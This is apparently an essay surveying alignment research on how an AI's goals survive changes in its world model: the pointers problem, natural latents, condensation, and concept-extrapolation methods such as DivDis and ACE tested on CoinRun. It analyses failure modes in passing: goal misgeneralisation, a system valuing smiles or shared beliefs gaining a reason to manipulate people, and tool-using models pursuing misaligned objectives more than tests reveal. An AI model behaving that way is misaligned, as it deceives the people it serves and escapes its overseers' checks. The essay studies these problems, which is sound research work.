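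Spizzirri agrees that continual updating is the right direction, but objects that it only replaces one fixed target with another, a "fresher dead snapshot". Between updates, the system still optimises for a concept that may be out of date. The harm surely depends on how quickly the concept goes out of date and how hard the system optimises in the meantime. A hospital that reviews its consent rule every week has a smaller problem than one that reviews it every ten years. Spizzirri also cites a finding that leading models with access to tools pursue misaligned objectives far more often than supervised evaluations suggest. This is evidence of a gap between testing and deployment, but it doesn't show that splitting concepts caused it.

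Spizzirri instead proposes an *open specification*, under which the system would form its values through continuing interaction with people and revise its own value concepts without waiting for developers to retrain it. Pärnpuu argues that even an agent whose goals are free to change has to carry them from one model of the world to the next, so the problem of rebinding would remain. Openness would not obviously help with consent either. An open specification would constantly depend on users' reactions, and if the system has cultivated their trust, those reactions are poor evidence of what they would accept without that trust. Spizzirri lists resistance to manipulation among the properties an open system must have, and acknowledges that its values might diverge from human ones in ways that are hard to detect, but he leaves the mechanism to later papers. Until there is one, if a system decides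 for itself that a relative's tick counts as consent, it would be hard to tell whether its values had developed or drifted.

### Asking the designers

An agent can settle a disputed case by asking the people who set its goal. They can make a decision that no formula contains, and if Hart is right, they may have to make it on the spot. Yudkowsky suggests that an agent unsure how to reinterpret its goal should query its programmers, but he points out that "programmer" is also a concept in the agent's ontology. An agent that understood its programmers as things made of classical carbon atoms might find nothing in a quantum universe that fits that description, and it would then need to ask someone what "programmer" means.

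The concept of "the designers" can also split. The original programmers may have left, or another company may have bought the system. If a programmer could be copied, as in Wei Dai's examples, the copies might give different answers. The system can't settle which of these people count as designers by asking the designers, because it would already have to know who they are.

A system that doubts why it should listen to its designers can still ask them what to do, but not if it has lost track of who they are. The Arbital entry imagines aliens whose sense of right and wrong consists in obeying a Hive Queen who knows everything. When they begin to suspect that she doesn't, Yudkowsky remarks, they will probably ask her what to do about it. They can do this because they still know who she is.

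The regress is less threatening if the agent doesn't discard its old ontology immediately. While its old concept of a programmer still picks out the right people in ordinary cases, the agent can use it to find them and ask how the concept should carry over. A rough definition is enough, since the agent only needs to reach someone with the authority to refine it. But an agent that has reorganised its model to save computation may no longer have the old concept, and one whose concept has shifted slightly may ask the wrong people without noticing. Yudkowsky suggests identifying the programmers as the agents who caused the system's code to exist. The system could then look for them without knowing what they are made of, but it would still have to recognise causes and agents in its new ontology.

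## Can a specification refer to things in the world rather than to a description of them?

An agent can try to refer to its programmers without relying on its old description of them by looking for whoever caused its code to exist. If a value could refer to the world in this way, it might survive a change of ontology. Suppose someone wants her friend to be happy, and judges whether he is by his smiles, his messages and his voice on the phone. These are only signs of what she wants. If he faked them all, she would be wrong to feel satisfied. If he moved abroad and never wrote again, she would still want him to be happy, although she would never find out whether he was.

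### The pointers problem

When a person cares about a friend's happiness, that happiness is a latent variable in her model of the world. Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that most of what people value is like this. People care about trees, cars and each other, and they infer all of these from light and sound. They care about the true values of these variables, not their own estimates. An AI system that acts for people has its own model with its own variables, so a specification has to establish "what functions of what variables (if any)" in that model correspond to the ones people care about. Wentworth calls this the *pointers problem*.

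Write $\Lambda$ for the latent variables in the woman's model $H$, and $U(\Lambda)$ for how much she values them. By her own lights, the best action is the $a$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_H[\,U(\Lambda)\mid a\,].$$

A system that calculates this with her model repeats her mistakes. If she wrongly thinks a new job would cheer her friend up, the system will get him the job. A system that uses its own, better model may find no $\Lambda$ in it, and then $U$ has no input. De Blanc's agent had a similar problem, but his formula compares two models that are both written out in full. Nobody can read a person's model of the world, and people only partly know their own.

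Asking her to rate possible futures doesn't avoid the problem. If the system shows her photographs, she will prefer the futures in which her friend smiles, and the system may learn to produce smiles. In Wentworth's example, someone comparing pictures from two worlds may not notice a genocide in one of them. If they give low ratings only to worlds where mass graves appear in the news, the system may learn that they prefer genocides to go unreported. More pictures would not be enough because, as *The Pointers Problem Distilled* points out, nobody can acquire data on another person's inner experience.

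Some latent variables correspond to nothing in the world. A person might want ghosts to be happy, for example, but that wish probably doesn't refer to anything real. Wentworth thinks many variables do correspond to something, though. Even an alien with a radically different model of the world could notice that it can learn about other trees by examining one, so the pattern people call "tree" is useful to anyone making predictions.

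One reader replied that an advanced system will know what people mean by their words, so people can point to a variable by describing it in English. The remaining problem would be getting the system to care about it. Another reader objected that the system might use the same word for something else. Its concept of a fusion generator might capture the most efficient way of producing fusion and leave out the safety features that people take for granted. The fluency of today's language models makes the first reply stronger than it was in 2020, but it doesn't resolve the second reader's objection.

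The alignment researcher Abram Demski raised a different objection. He doubts that anyone should impose a general method for matching variables, because how to handle a concept like "ghost" also depends on what people would endorse on reflection. Wentworth answered that a general method is probably possible if it can return an error when nothing matches. For many purposes, it would be enough for the method to find the matches that exist and never return a false one.

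### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell give conditions under which a match must exist. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may use different latent variables to explain them. Alice's latent variable $\Lambda$ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions.

- Mediation: once one knows $\Lambda$, learning about one part tells one nothing more about the other.
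- Redundancy: one can work out $\Lambda$ from either part alone.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in a closed container. Measuring any reasonably large region gives nearly the same temperature, a property called redundancy. Mediation means that, given the temperature, the exact motions of the molecules in one region provide almost no information about those in a distant region.

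In practice the conditions hold only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. The *entropy* $H(\Lambda\mid X_1)$ is the average uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains after seeing $X_1$. The *mutual information* $I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)$ is the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ still share once $\Lambda$ is known. Exact mediation makes the mutual information zero, and exact redundancy makes both $H(\Lambda\mid X_1)$ and $H(\Lambda\mid X_2)$ zero.

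For example, half the coins in a bag land heads 90% of the time, and the other half land tails 90% of the time. Alice draws one coin and flips it in two batches. Her latent variable is the kind of coin, which is one bit of information. Mediation holds exactly, because the two batches are independent given the kind. Redundancy depends on the size of the batches. A single flip leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the kind, three flips leave 0.14, and ten leave only 0.003.

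The theorem on translation limits how much of Alice's latent variable can be missing from Bob's:

$$H(\Lambda_A\mid\Lambda_B)\ \le\ I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda_B)+H(\Lambda_A\mid X_1)+H(\Lambda_A\mid X_2).$$

If the two batches are independent given Bob's variable, that variable must contain everything they have in common. Both batches reveal the kind of coin, so Bob's variable must contain that too. With ten flips per batch, someone who knows Bob's variable has at most 0.005 bits of uncertainty about the kind of coin. With one flip per batch, the limit is 0.94 bits, which guarantees almost nothing.

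Instead of thinking in terms of kinds of coin, Bob might record only the number of heads in the first batch, which would in effect make $X_1$ his latent variable. Alice could still work out the kind of coin from his record. Conversely, since Bob could always use either batch as his latent variable, Alice can be sure of a translation only if each batch alone determines hers. So only natural latents guarantee a translation.

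Wentworth and Lorell work through a harder case, in which the coin's bias is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Carol flips the coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in the first. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this, almost all of it from coins that are close to fair. The theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the more frequent side. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is correct but loose.

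Neither variable in this example comfortably meets both conditions. No finite batch reveals the exact bias. Knowing only which side is more frequent leaves the batches dependent, because a batch with 900 heads makes another with about 900 likely. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover, but coarser rounding leaves more of the dependence unexplained. So even a coin fits the theory best when its bias can take only a few well-separated values.

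### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree about the probabilities of everything in $X_1$ and $X_2$. This is less demanding than it sounds, because they may disagree about the rest of the world, but their agreement about $X_1$ and $X_2$ has to be very close. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes this weakness. For example, suppose two disks each hold a million random bits. Alice is certain that the disks are unrelated, and Bob thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that one is a copy of the other. Their predictions hardly differ. But Alice needs no latent variable, whereas Bob needs one that holds the entire contents when the disks match, or about 1,000 bits on average. Bob's variable is very nearly natural in his own model, but nothing in Alice's model corresponds to it.

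This matters because people want a capable system to predict better than they do. Its probabilities might match theirs for everyday events but differ for rare ones, and the concepts needed for the rare events could then fail to translate.

Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same parts, and Bob's latent variable must account for the whole connection between those parts. If he has noticed only some of that connection, the mutual information in the formula is large and the guarantee weakens accordingly.

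Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that Bob's variable contains the information, not that he has a separate variable for it or that anyone could find it. Suppose the friend's happiness were a natural latent over his phone calls in two weeks. A system that stored the first week's recordings and used them to predict the second week's calls would contain his happiness in the theorem's sense. A specification would still have to extract it from the recordings, which is most of the original problem. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

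The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is the stronger claim that many kinds of minds in the same environment will come to use approximately the same concepts. The theorem gives it some support. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for the connection between the parts, so a system with little memory for what it needs to predict benefits from representing that variable and not much else. It is also the largest variable that each part determines, so a system that can't rely on any single input benefits from tracking it. Measurements of how similar trained networks are provide separate, mixed evidence of convergence. But a system with plenty of memory has little need to store only the smallest variable, so learned systems may well have natural latents as concepts alongside many others. Even if the hypothesis is true, people's values may not refer to the shared concepts.

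### Condensation

Natural latents put everything two parts share into a single variable. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, set out in a 2025 paper, allows many variables that each concern different things. Demski (2025) explains it in *Condensation* with the example of an information desk. Clerks answer questions from a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The notebooks should be organized so that the clerk carries as little text as possible. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both need differential equations, that material should go in its own notebook with both tags. Otherwise, when a visitor asks about both subjects, the clerk has to carry the same material twice.

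*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A coin flip chooses the topic "animals" or "tools", and then each of three words is one of two from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". Storing each word separately takes two bits per word, so answering a question about two words requires reading four bits. But the two words contain only three bits of information, because they share a topic. If one notebook holds the topic and is tagged with all three words, and three other notebooks each hold the one bit that picks a word within the topic, a clerk answering the question reads exactly three bits. If the topic is tagged with only two of the words, some questions again require reading extra bits. The theory therefore rewards finding both the right concept and what it is about.

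Eisenstat proved that if two people condense the same data perfectly, their concepts correspond. For any set of questions, the notebooks tagged with at least those questions hold the same information in both systems. *A Summary of Condensation* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement between two natural latents is the special case of this correspondence with only one shared variable. Condensation can also handle hierarchies, such as clusters of points that belong to larger groups.

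However, perfect condensation keeps the demanding requirement of the earlier theory. As Gillen and Chiang explain, anyone must be able to work out each shared variable from any one of the things it is about. Demski adds that perfect condensation is sometimes impossible, even approximately, and that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, which shapes the concepts of any real system.

In *Research Directions in Condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) relaxes the condition so that a variable only has to be recoverable from enough of its observations together. In his example, each observation is the sum of two rolls from a collection of biased dice. One sum gives little information about either die, but many sums involving the same die reveal its bias. He expects two people's concepts to match one-to-one when the concepts are about sufficiently different sets of things, and says less artificial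 examples would help.

He also describes cases in which we shouldn't expect a one-to-one match. Someone might summarise a long random walk by recording its position at a few chosen times and then at more times in between. Someone else might choose different times. Their records wouldn't match one by one, but a few of one person's records would nearly determine each of the other's. Similarly, the woman's concept of happiness might correspond to several of a system's variables taken together. She could still state her value in terms of them, but she would have to find the right combination.

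Kirchner's experiments seem to be the first to calculate how well concepts from a trained network score as condensations. Kirchner compared three ways of extracting concepts from small language models. A *sparse autoencoder* describes a network's activity by a few active features at a time, *principal component analysis* finds the directions in which the activity varies most, and random directions were the control. On artificial data with seven known concepts, the sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score, and the other methods scored much lower. It also scored best on the openings of children's stories. Principal component analysis scored best on a task where the shared concept was which of 50 words had appeared earlier, because the sparse autoencoder used a separate feature for each word.

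These results show that the score can distinguish good descriptions from bad ones in simple settings. Kirchner stresses that the central claim, that two good descriptions will agree, remains untested. A direct test would be to train two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and, if both score well, check whether they found the same concepts.

### Searching for the cause of pictures of diamonds

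Proving that a concept exists somewhere in a system's model doesn't tell a programmer where to look. Yudkowsky proposes making the diamond maximizer's model searchable from the start. The agent would consider only hypotheses written in a language of objects, causes and categories, whereas AIXI accepts any computer program as an explanation. The hypothesis that best explained the evidence might then already contain diamond as, say, category 803,844, and programmers would know how to read the list of categories.

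One candidate language is the *dynamic Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, repeated at each time step. Such networks can represent any computer with limited memory, so using only them rules out very little. But unlike an arbitrary program, a network has identifiable causes, which gives the programmers two ways to connect the goal to things in the world.

Programmers who want an agent to make diamond could describe diamond's structure. A search of the agent's model might look for things made of six of one component, six of another and six of a third, each joined to four similar things in a tetrahedron. The search could run again whenever the agent revised its model, so the goal would not depend on how the model numbers its categories. This works only while the new model still describes carbon in terms of such components, and the programmers have to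 guess in advance what those descriptions will look like.

Instead of describing diamonds, designers could show the agent pictures of them and define its goal as making more of whatever caused the pictures. This resembles how people point to things they don't fully understand. Making more pictures would not meet the goal, since the goal refers to their cause.

The problem is that every picture has many causes. A photograph of a diamond depends on the stone, the lamp, the camera and the jeweller who commissioned it. If the programmers used one camera throughout, the specification could refer to the camera as easily as to the stone. They could vary everything except the diamonds and look for what the pictures still have in common, which is close to testing for redundancy. This would rule out the camera, but not a wider category of hard, transparent stones, unless some of the evidence distinguishes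 diamond from cubic zirconia. Similarly, the cause of the friend's smiles could be his happiness, his good manners or a wish to reassure her.

A searchable language also doesn't guarantee a searchable hypothesis. Because the language is so general, the simplest network that fits the evidence might simulate another program that simulates the world. The diamonds would then be hidden in the simulation, much as they were for AIXI-atomic.

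Yudkowsky mentions a stranger failure, which he credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A very advanced agent might reason that distant superintelligences are running many simulations of agents like itself. If it couldn't tell whether it was in one, the most probable cause of its pictures could be a superintelligence's computer. The superintelligences could then influence its goal by choosing what to simulate. This depends on speculative assumptions, but it shows that a goal defined by causes inherits any mistake or uncertainty in the agent's beliefs about where its data come from.

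A commenter on Wentworth's essay proposed a different restriction. Designers would write one simple model in which the goal makes sense, and the agent would consider only hypotheses that come with a map into it. If hypothesis $h$ has states $s$ and the map is $\phi_h$, the value of a state is

$$U_h(s)=r(\phi_h(s)),$$

where $r$ is the reward in the designers' model. De Blanc's method looks for such a map after the agent has changed its ontology, whereas here no hypothesis is admissible without one, so the goal can never lose its meaning. But two hypotheses can fit all the evidence and have maps that disagree about a case. One might map the sedated patient's tick to consent and the other to its absence, and the commenter leaves open what the agent could learn in such situations.

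### Do consent and dignity behave like temperature?

Coins, dice and gases are convenient examples because each has a single quantity that shows up repeatedly. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes work on natural latents for having too few worked examples and for tying the mathematics too loosely to different kinds of concept. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the field has the equivalent of only one to ten full-time researchers. None of the worked examples above is a moral concept, so whether the theory covers human values is largely a matter of argument.

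Some values clearly fail the conditions when the parts are chosen in an obvious way. Whether someone kept a promise depends on both what they promised and what they did. If a person might have promised either to come or to stay away, and might then have done either, knowing only the promise or only the action may reveal nothing about whether they kept their word. Redundancy fails because the concept concerns a relation between the parts. Consent is similar, since it depends on both what the hospital asked and what the patient understood and agreed to. Dignity is probably harder still. A nurse who enters without knocking may offend one patient and reassure another who is afraid of being alone, so no single part of the scene determines whether the nurse treated the patient with dignity.

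Defenders of the theory can reply that these are the wrong parts to consider. Different latent variables are natural over different regions of the world, and a broken promise usually leaves traces in several people's memories. Any one of these memories may be enough to establish what happened, which would restore redundancy. This reply works well for public events, but the variable recovered from people's memories may be what they believe happened. If everyone falsely believes that the patient agreed, their memories all point to consent. A system whose goal referred to this shared belief would have a strong reason to influence what people believed, much as a system that valued smiles would have a reason to produce them.

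It is also unclear what would make consent in a hospital the same concept as consent to a contract. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) starts from a similar puzzle. The redness of a marker may be natural over the marker's parts, and the redness of a car over the car's parts, but something has to make them both redness. The essay proves that a latent variable that stays natural under every mixture of several situations is also natural in each of them, but it leaves the connection to redness for later. To apply this result to consent, one would first have to show that some variable stays natural across settings as different as hospitals and contracts.

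Suppose consent approximately passes the tests. The hospital's records might have two parts, the ticked box and the doctor's notes, and we might nearly always be able to tell from either one whether the patient consented. If one in a thousand patients who tick the box did not understand the request, and nobody consents without ticking it, the box leaves at most 0.011 bits of uncertainty about consent, which is an excellent result by the standards of the coin examples.

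But a system whose only relevant concept is "ticked box" also satisfies the theorem. The box trivially accounts for any connection between itself and the notes, so it is a permissible latent variable for Bob, and consent can be recovered from it to within 0.011 bits. That average error comes entirely from cases like the sedated patient. The guarantee limits only the average error, so it can hold even if the translation fails for every patient the rule was meant to protect.

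## Can a system learn a human concept and extend it to new cases?

A system can judge consent correctly for almost every patient and still misjudge it for every sedated one. To avoid this, designers might have the system learn the concept by watching what people do or asking them about cases, and also give it a procedure for cases unlike those it learned from. Researchers have built small versions of both the learning method and the procedure.

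### Inferring concepts and values together

Rane and colleagues give the mathematics behind the two observers in their maze study. From a route $\zeta$, standard inverse reinforcement learning calculates how probable each reward $R$ is:

$$P(R\mid\zeta)\ \propto\ P(\zeta\mid R)\,P(R).$$

The term $P(\zeta\mid R)$ is the probability that someone with those rewards would take this route. It depends on what the person thinks each step will do, and the standard method assumes that they know the true layout, $T$. Rane and colleagues treat the layout the person has in mind, $\tilde T$, as a second unknown:

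$$P(R,\tilde T\mid\zeta)\ \propto\ P(\zeta\mid R,\tilde T)\,P(R,\tilde T).$$

We can illustrate what this changes with made-up numbers for Alice, who prefers the bakery but doesn't know about the unlocked building. On the first of three mornings, she can reach the bakery by an open street. On the other two, she can reach it only through the building. She goes to the bakery on the first morning and to the fast-food place on the other two. Suppose someone who thinks both places are reachable goes to the preferred one 90% of the time, and someone who thinks only one is reachable always goes to that one. The table gives the probability of Alice's three choices under each combination of preference and knowledge.

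| | Knows about the building | Doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the bakery | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Prefers fast food | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

An observer that assumes she knows about the building uses only the first column and is 90% sure that she prefers fast food. An observer that starts with all four combinations equally likely ends up 83% sure that she prefers the bakery and 92% sure that she doesn't know about the building. Without the first morning, the second observer would be only 36% sure that she prefers the bakery, because when someone can see only one option, taking it reveals nothing about her preferences.

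Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how far apart the plans based on the two kinds of inference can be in value:

$$\frac{\gamma\,r\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight on the future, $r$ is the size of the largest reward, and $\delta$ is the gap between the two layouts' predictions for the step on which they differ most (2 when each is certain of a different result). They conclude that the risk grows rapidly with the mismatch, but an upper limit can't establish that by itself. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and rewards lie between $-1$ and 1, a single passage that the walker mistakes for a wall gives a limit of 180, although no two plans can differ by more than 20. The maze simulations are better evidence that the error can be serious.

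In the human experiment, 100 participants watched replays of four simulated walkers, each in three mazes. They said whether each walker realised it could use the passages and which goal it preferred. When the walker understood the passages, 98% or 99% identified its preferred goal, depending on which goal it was. When it didn't, 98% were right if it preferred the goal it could always reach, but only 70% were right if it could reach its preferred goal in just one maze. So people do reason about each other's concepts, but in that last case three in ten made the same mistake as the observer that inferred only rewards. The participants' answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint model and 0.76 with the reward-only model. With only four scenarios, the difference between these correlations depends mostly on the one where 70% were right.

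The observer in this experiment already had the concept of a passage, and the researchers had hard-coded it as the one thing a walker might not understand. The observer could use joint inference to detect that a person was ignoring a distinction the observer made, but not to discover a distinction the observer lacked. Joint inference also doesn't determine how to apply a concept to a case nobody has judged.

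### When features that used to agree come apart

People have had to extend the concept of death in this way. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) points out that before the twentieth century people defined death as the heart stopping. The definition was easy to apply, and permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain reliably followed. Surgeons then learned to stop a patient's heart and have the patient walking the next day. A police robot using the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Doctors adopted a definition based on the brain, and they would have to change it again if they learned to rebuild brains.

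Armstrong calls this kind of breakdown *model splintering*. Most human concepts refer to a bundle of features that usually occur together, and a concept splinters when those features separate. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the concept to the new situations while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. Deciding which part of the meaning to keep is partly a moral choice. A learning method can identify the options, but it can't make that choice.

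Armstrong's formal definition makes the options explicit. Let $e$ be a situation described with a new, richer set of features, and $q(e)$ the same situation with the new features left out. If $R$ is the old reward, a new reward $R^*$ is a candidate when

$$R^*(e)=R(q(e))\quad\text{for every } e \text{ in the training cases.}$$

The reward has splintered if several simple candidate definitions of it agree on the training cases but disagree on other cases. For the hospital's system, "the patient ticked the box" and "the patient understood and agreed" are both candidates.

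The order in which a system learns features can hide the splintering of a concept. Suppose the system at first records only whether a patient ticked a box, and settles on "ticked box" as its reading of consent. Later it also starts to record sedation. If it compares its new description of the world with that reading, it finds no ambiguity, because the reading still depends only on the box. If it instead redescribes the original training cases using the new features, it finds that every patient who ticked the box was also awake, so "ticked box" and "ticked box while awake" both fit. A system should therefore check for splintering against the cases people judged, not against its own latest reading.

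Correlated features can stop being correlated because the world changes or because the system starts to describe the same world differently. A classifier that has seen only black cats and white dogs may get a white cat wrong even though its concepts haven't changed, whereas de Blanc's agent changes its concepts while the corridor stays the same. Armstrong's definition covers both, but the experiments so far test only what happens when the cases change.

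### Generating rival readings of a concept

Ordinary training produces one reading of a concept, usually the simplest that fits the training data. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a method, DivDis, that produces several readings and then chooses among them. In the paper's running example, a classifier trained on cows standing on grass and camels standing on sand could learn to tell apart the animals or only the backgrounds.

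1. Developers train one network with two outputs, or "heads", which share everything except the last layer. Both heads have to label the training pictures correctly.
2. The network also processes unlabelled pictures that include cows on sand and camels on grass. Training pushes the heads' answers on these towards statistical independence, so that knowing one head's answer doesn't help to predict the other's. Simply rewarding opposite answers would not be enough, because a head that always contradicts the other can do so using the same features.
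3. An optional term stops a head from giving the same answer to every unlabelled picture.
4. Developers find the unlabelled pictures on which the heads disagree most, have a person label a few of them, and keep the head that gets more of these right.

The first three steps minimise

$$\sum_i L_{\text{fit}}(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\ne j} I(f_i;f_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i L_{\text{balance}}(f_i),$$

where $f_i$ is the answer of head $i$, $I$ is the mutual information between two heads on the unlabelled pictures, and the $\lambda$s set the weight of each term.

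Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In training, every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. They scored each method on whichever combination of bird and background it handled worst. DivDis got 82.4% of those pictures right. Two networks trained independently got 34.8%, and choosing between them with the same kind of labels raised this only to 36.0%, because neither network had learned a good reading.

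That is also the method's main weakness, since nobody can choose a reading that no head has found. In another test, each picture combined four images, any of which predicted the label in training. Four heads did better than two on most of the four features, but on the hardest, a small photograph, the best head scored 53.4%, compared with 50% for guessing and an upper bound of 68.7%. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data) reports that adding readings does not fix the dependence of such methods on the learning algorithm and the unlabelled data. In standard image tests, using the second-best algorithm lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. The method in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) needs no separate set of unlabelled data, which removes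 one of these dependencies.

### The CoinRun test

The best-known test of concept extrapolation uses CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent starts on the left and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training the coin is always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" earn the same reward. When researchers move the coin, a trained agent still avoids the obstacles but runs past the coin to the end. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal from the intended one. If $\pi$ is what the agent does, $\pi^R$ the best way to pursue the intended goal, and $\pi^{R'}$ the best way to pursue the other one, then

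$$\pi\approx\pi^{R'}\approx\pi^{R}\ \text{ in training},\qquad \pi\approx\pi^{R'}\not\approx\pi^{R}\ \text{ in the new situation.}$$

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to correct this in *CoinRun* with a method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). Their agent explored 50 levels in which the coin had moved, without receiving any reward. ACE compared images from these levels with rewarded and unrewarded images from training, and produced two candidate rewards, which matched "get to the end" and "get the coin". One version of the agent, which they call prudent, maximised the average of the two. For the other version, a person looked at one high-scoring image for each candidate and picked the right candidate. This version then practised on the new levels for 100,000 steps, with that candidate as its reward. The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 levels.

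| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple baseline that keeps moving right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both readings | 65.42% |
| ACE, reading chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", is too strong for an agent that misses the coin in 28% of levels. Its claim of a fourfold improvement compares gains over the baseline, 16.2 points against 3.6. The ACE agent had also practised on levels like those in the test, and the standard agent had not, so some of the gain may come from practice. The experiment included no agent trained on real rewards for moved coins, which would have shown how high a score was possible. The ACE agent's behaviour is more persuasive than its scores. In one level, the standard agent jumps against the right-hand wall forever with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent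 turns back and gets the coin.

Armstrong and colleagues described ACE as proprietary and didn't explain how it reached its two readings, so other researchers couldn't repeat the test from the paper. Two years later, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) published a version of the algorithm, marked "patent pending", in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* and tested it on classifying images and text.

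The published version corrects a flaw in DivDis. If half the unlabelled pictures show a cow on sand or a camel on grass, a perfect animal head and a perfect background head are independent, as DivDis requires. If only a tenth do, the two perfect heads agree 90% of the time and share about 0.53 bits of information, so DivDis penalises them for being right. ACE requires disagreement only on a chosen share of the unlabelled examples. For each example $x$, it calculates how likely the heads are to split in a particular way, such as

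$$p_{(0,1)}(x)=p_1(0\mid x)\,p_2(1\mid x),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two heads give to each answer. It then picks the examples with the highest values and trains the heads to disagree about those more confidently.

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets, varying how often the two readings conflicted in the unlabelled data. When they set ACE's minimum share of conflicts to half, it beat DivDis and the other methods if at least half the examples were conflicts, but did poorly if fewer were. With the minimum set to a tenth, it did best when a tenth of the examples were conflicts. In its developers' own tests, therefore, ACE outperforms DivDis if the minimum share is set well. They report that the share can be estimated without labels.

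Cases that matter for values may be much rarer than any in this comparison. If one in a thousand ticked boxes comes from a patient who didn't understand, 10,000 records contain about ten such cases. ACE at its lower setting would train the heads to disagree on 1,000 of those records, nearly all of them ordinary. The comparison also used only two readings at a time. Two readings can disagree on a yes-or-no answer in only two ways, while ten can disagree in 1,022.

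An independent study of CoinRun suggests a different obstacle, which is that an agent's uncertainty may not show when it needs help. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a standard agent ask an expert for its next move whenever it seemed uncertain. Asking helped, but asking at random moments worked better than asking based on any of five measures of the agent's uncertainty about its actions, and about as well as asking based on two measures of how unusual the scene was. The agent mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall, having already passed the coin.

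To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask. The helper that saw the screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The helper that saw only the agent's internal representation asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%), and mostly near ledges. The researchers conclude that the agent probably doesn't represent the coin at all. Running right was enough in training, so it had no need to. If so, the agent could not have distinguished the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the wall. ACE worked from images of the screen, which may be why it could find an interpretation of the goal that the standard agent's concepts did not contain.

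Better training might have taught the agent to respond to the coin. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider a mouse searching mazes for cheese that is nearly always in the corner. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in one maze in a thousand. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, so training that is accurate only to within 0.01 may never correct it. They propose letting an adversary choose training mazes that maximize the mouse's *regret*, the gap between its score and the best possible score. A mouse that ignores the cheese is then trained on many mazes where the cheese is not in the corner. They prove that if training brings the worst-case regret within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum, the mouse scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mix of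 the available mazes. In experiments, current methods of this kind were more robust than standard training but still sometimes produced the wrong goal.

The proof assumes that the reward is reliable in the unusual mazes, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that real reward functions may be wrong in just such cases. This hardly matters in the cheese mazes, because anyone can see where the cheese is. The method corrects a system trained on too few unusual cases, but only if someone already knows the right answers to those cases.

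### When the person can't see the decisive feature

In all these tests, people could recognise what separated the readings. A person choosing between two CoinRun images can see the coin, and a person labelling a cow on sand can see that it is a cow. Daniels and colleagues define the problem so that the rival readings are all human concepts, each with a definite answer for every input. They hope that ACE will find such concepts because it puts boundaries where there are few examples, and human concepts may have their boundaries there too. They appeal to the natural abstraction hypothesis to support this assumption. Their main comparison scores the heads against two labels already in the datasets, so a head that found a real distinction nobody had named would count as a failure.

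Suppose the hospital's system can distinguish two states of sedation that look alike to the staff. Patients in the first state take in an explanation, while those in the second only seem to. The system has a broad reading of consent, which accepts a tick in either state, and a narrow one, which accepts it only in the first. The readings differ for patients in the second state, so the system asks the staff to judge whether 16 of those patients consented.

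The staff see 16 drowsy patients who nodded and ticked the box. If they accept all 16, every judgment supports the broad reading. But as with the security flaw that Lang and Forré's evaluator missed, these judgments can't show whether the difference matters to the staff, and asking about more patients of the same kind would not help.

If the staff are unsure and in effect answer at random, DivDis still keeps whichever head agrees with more of their answers. The heads would tie only 20% of the time, so chance would decide which one is kept the other 80%. Developers could guard against this by requiring a clear majority, since random answers produce a split of 12 to 4 or wider only about 8% of the time. No majority requirement would catch the unanimous staff, however strict it was.

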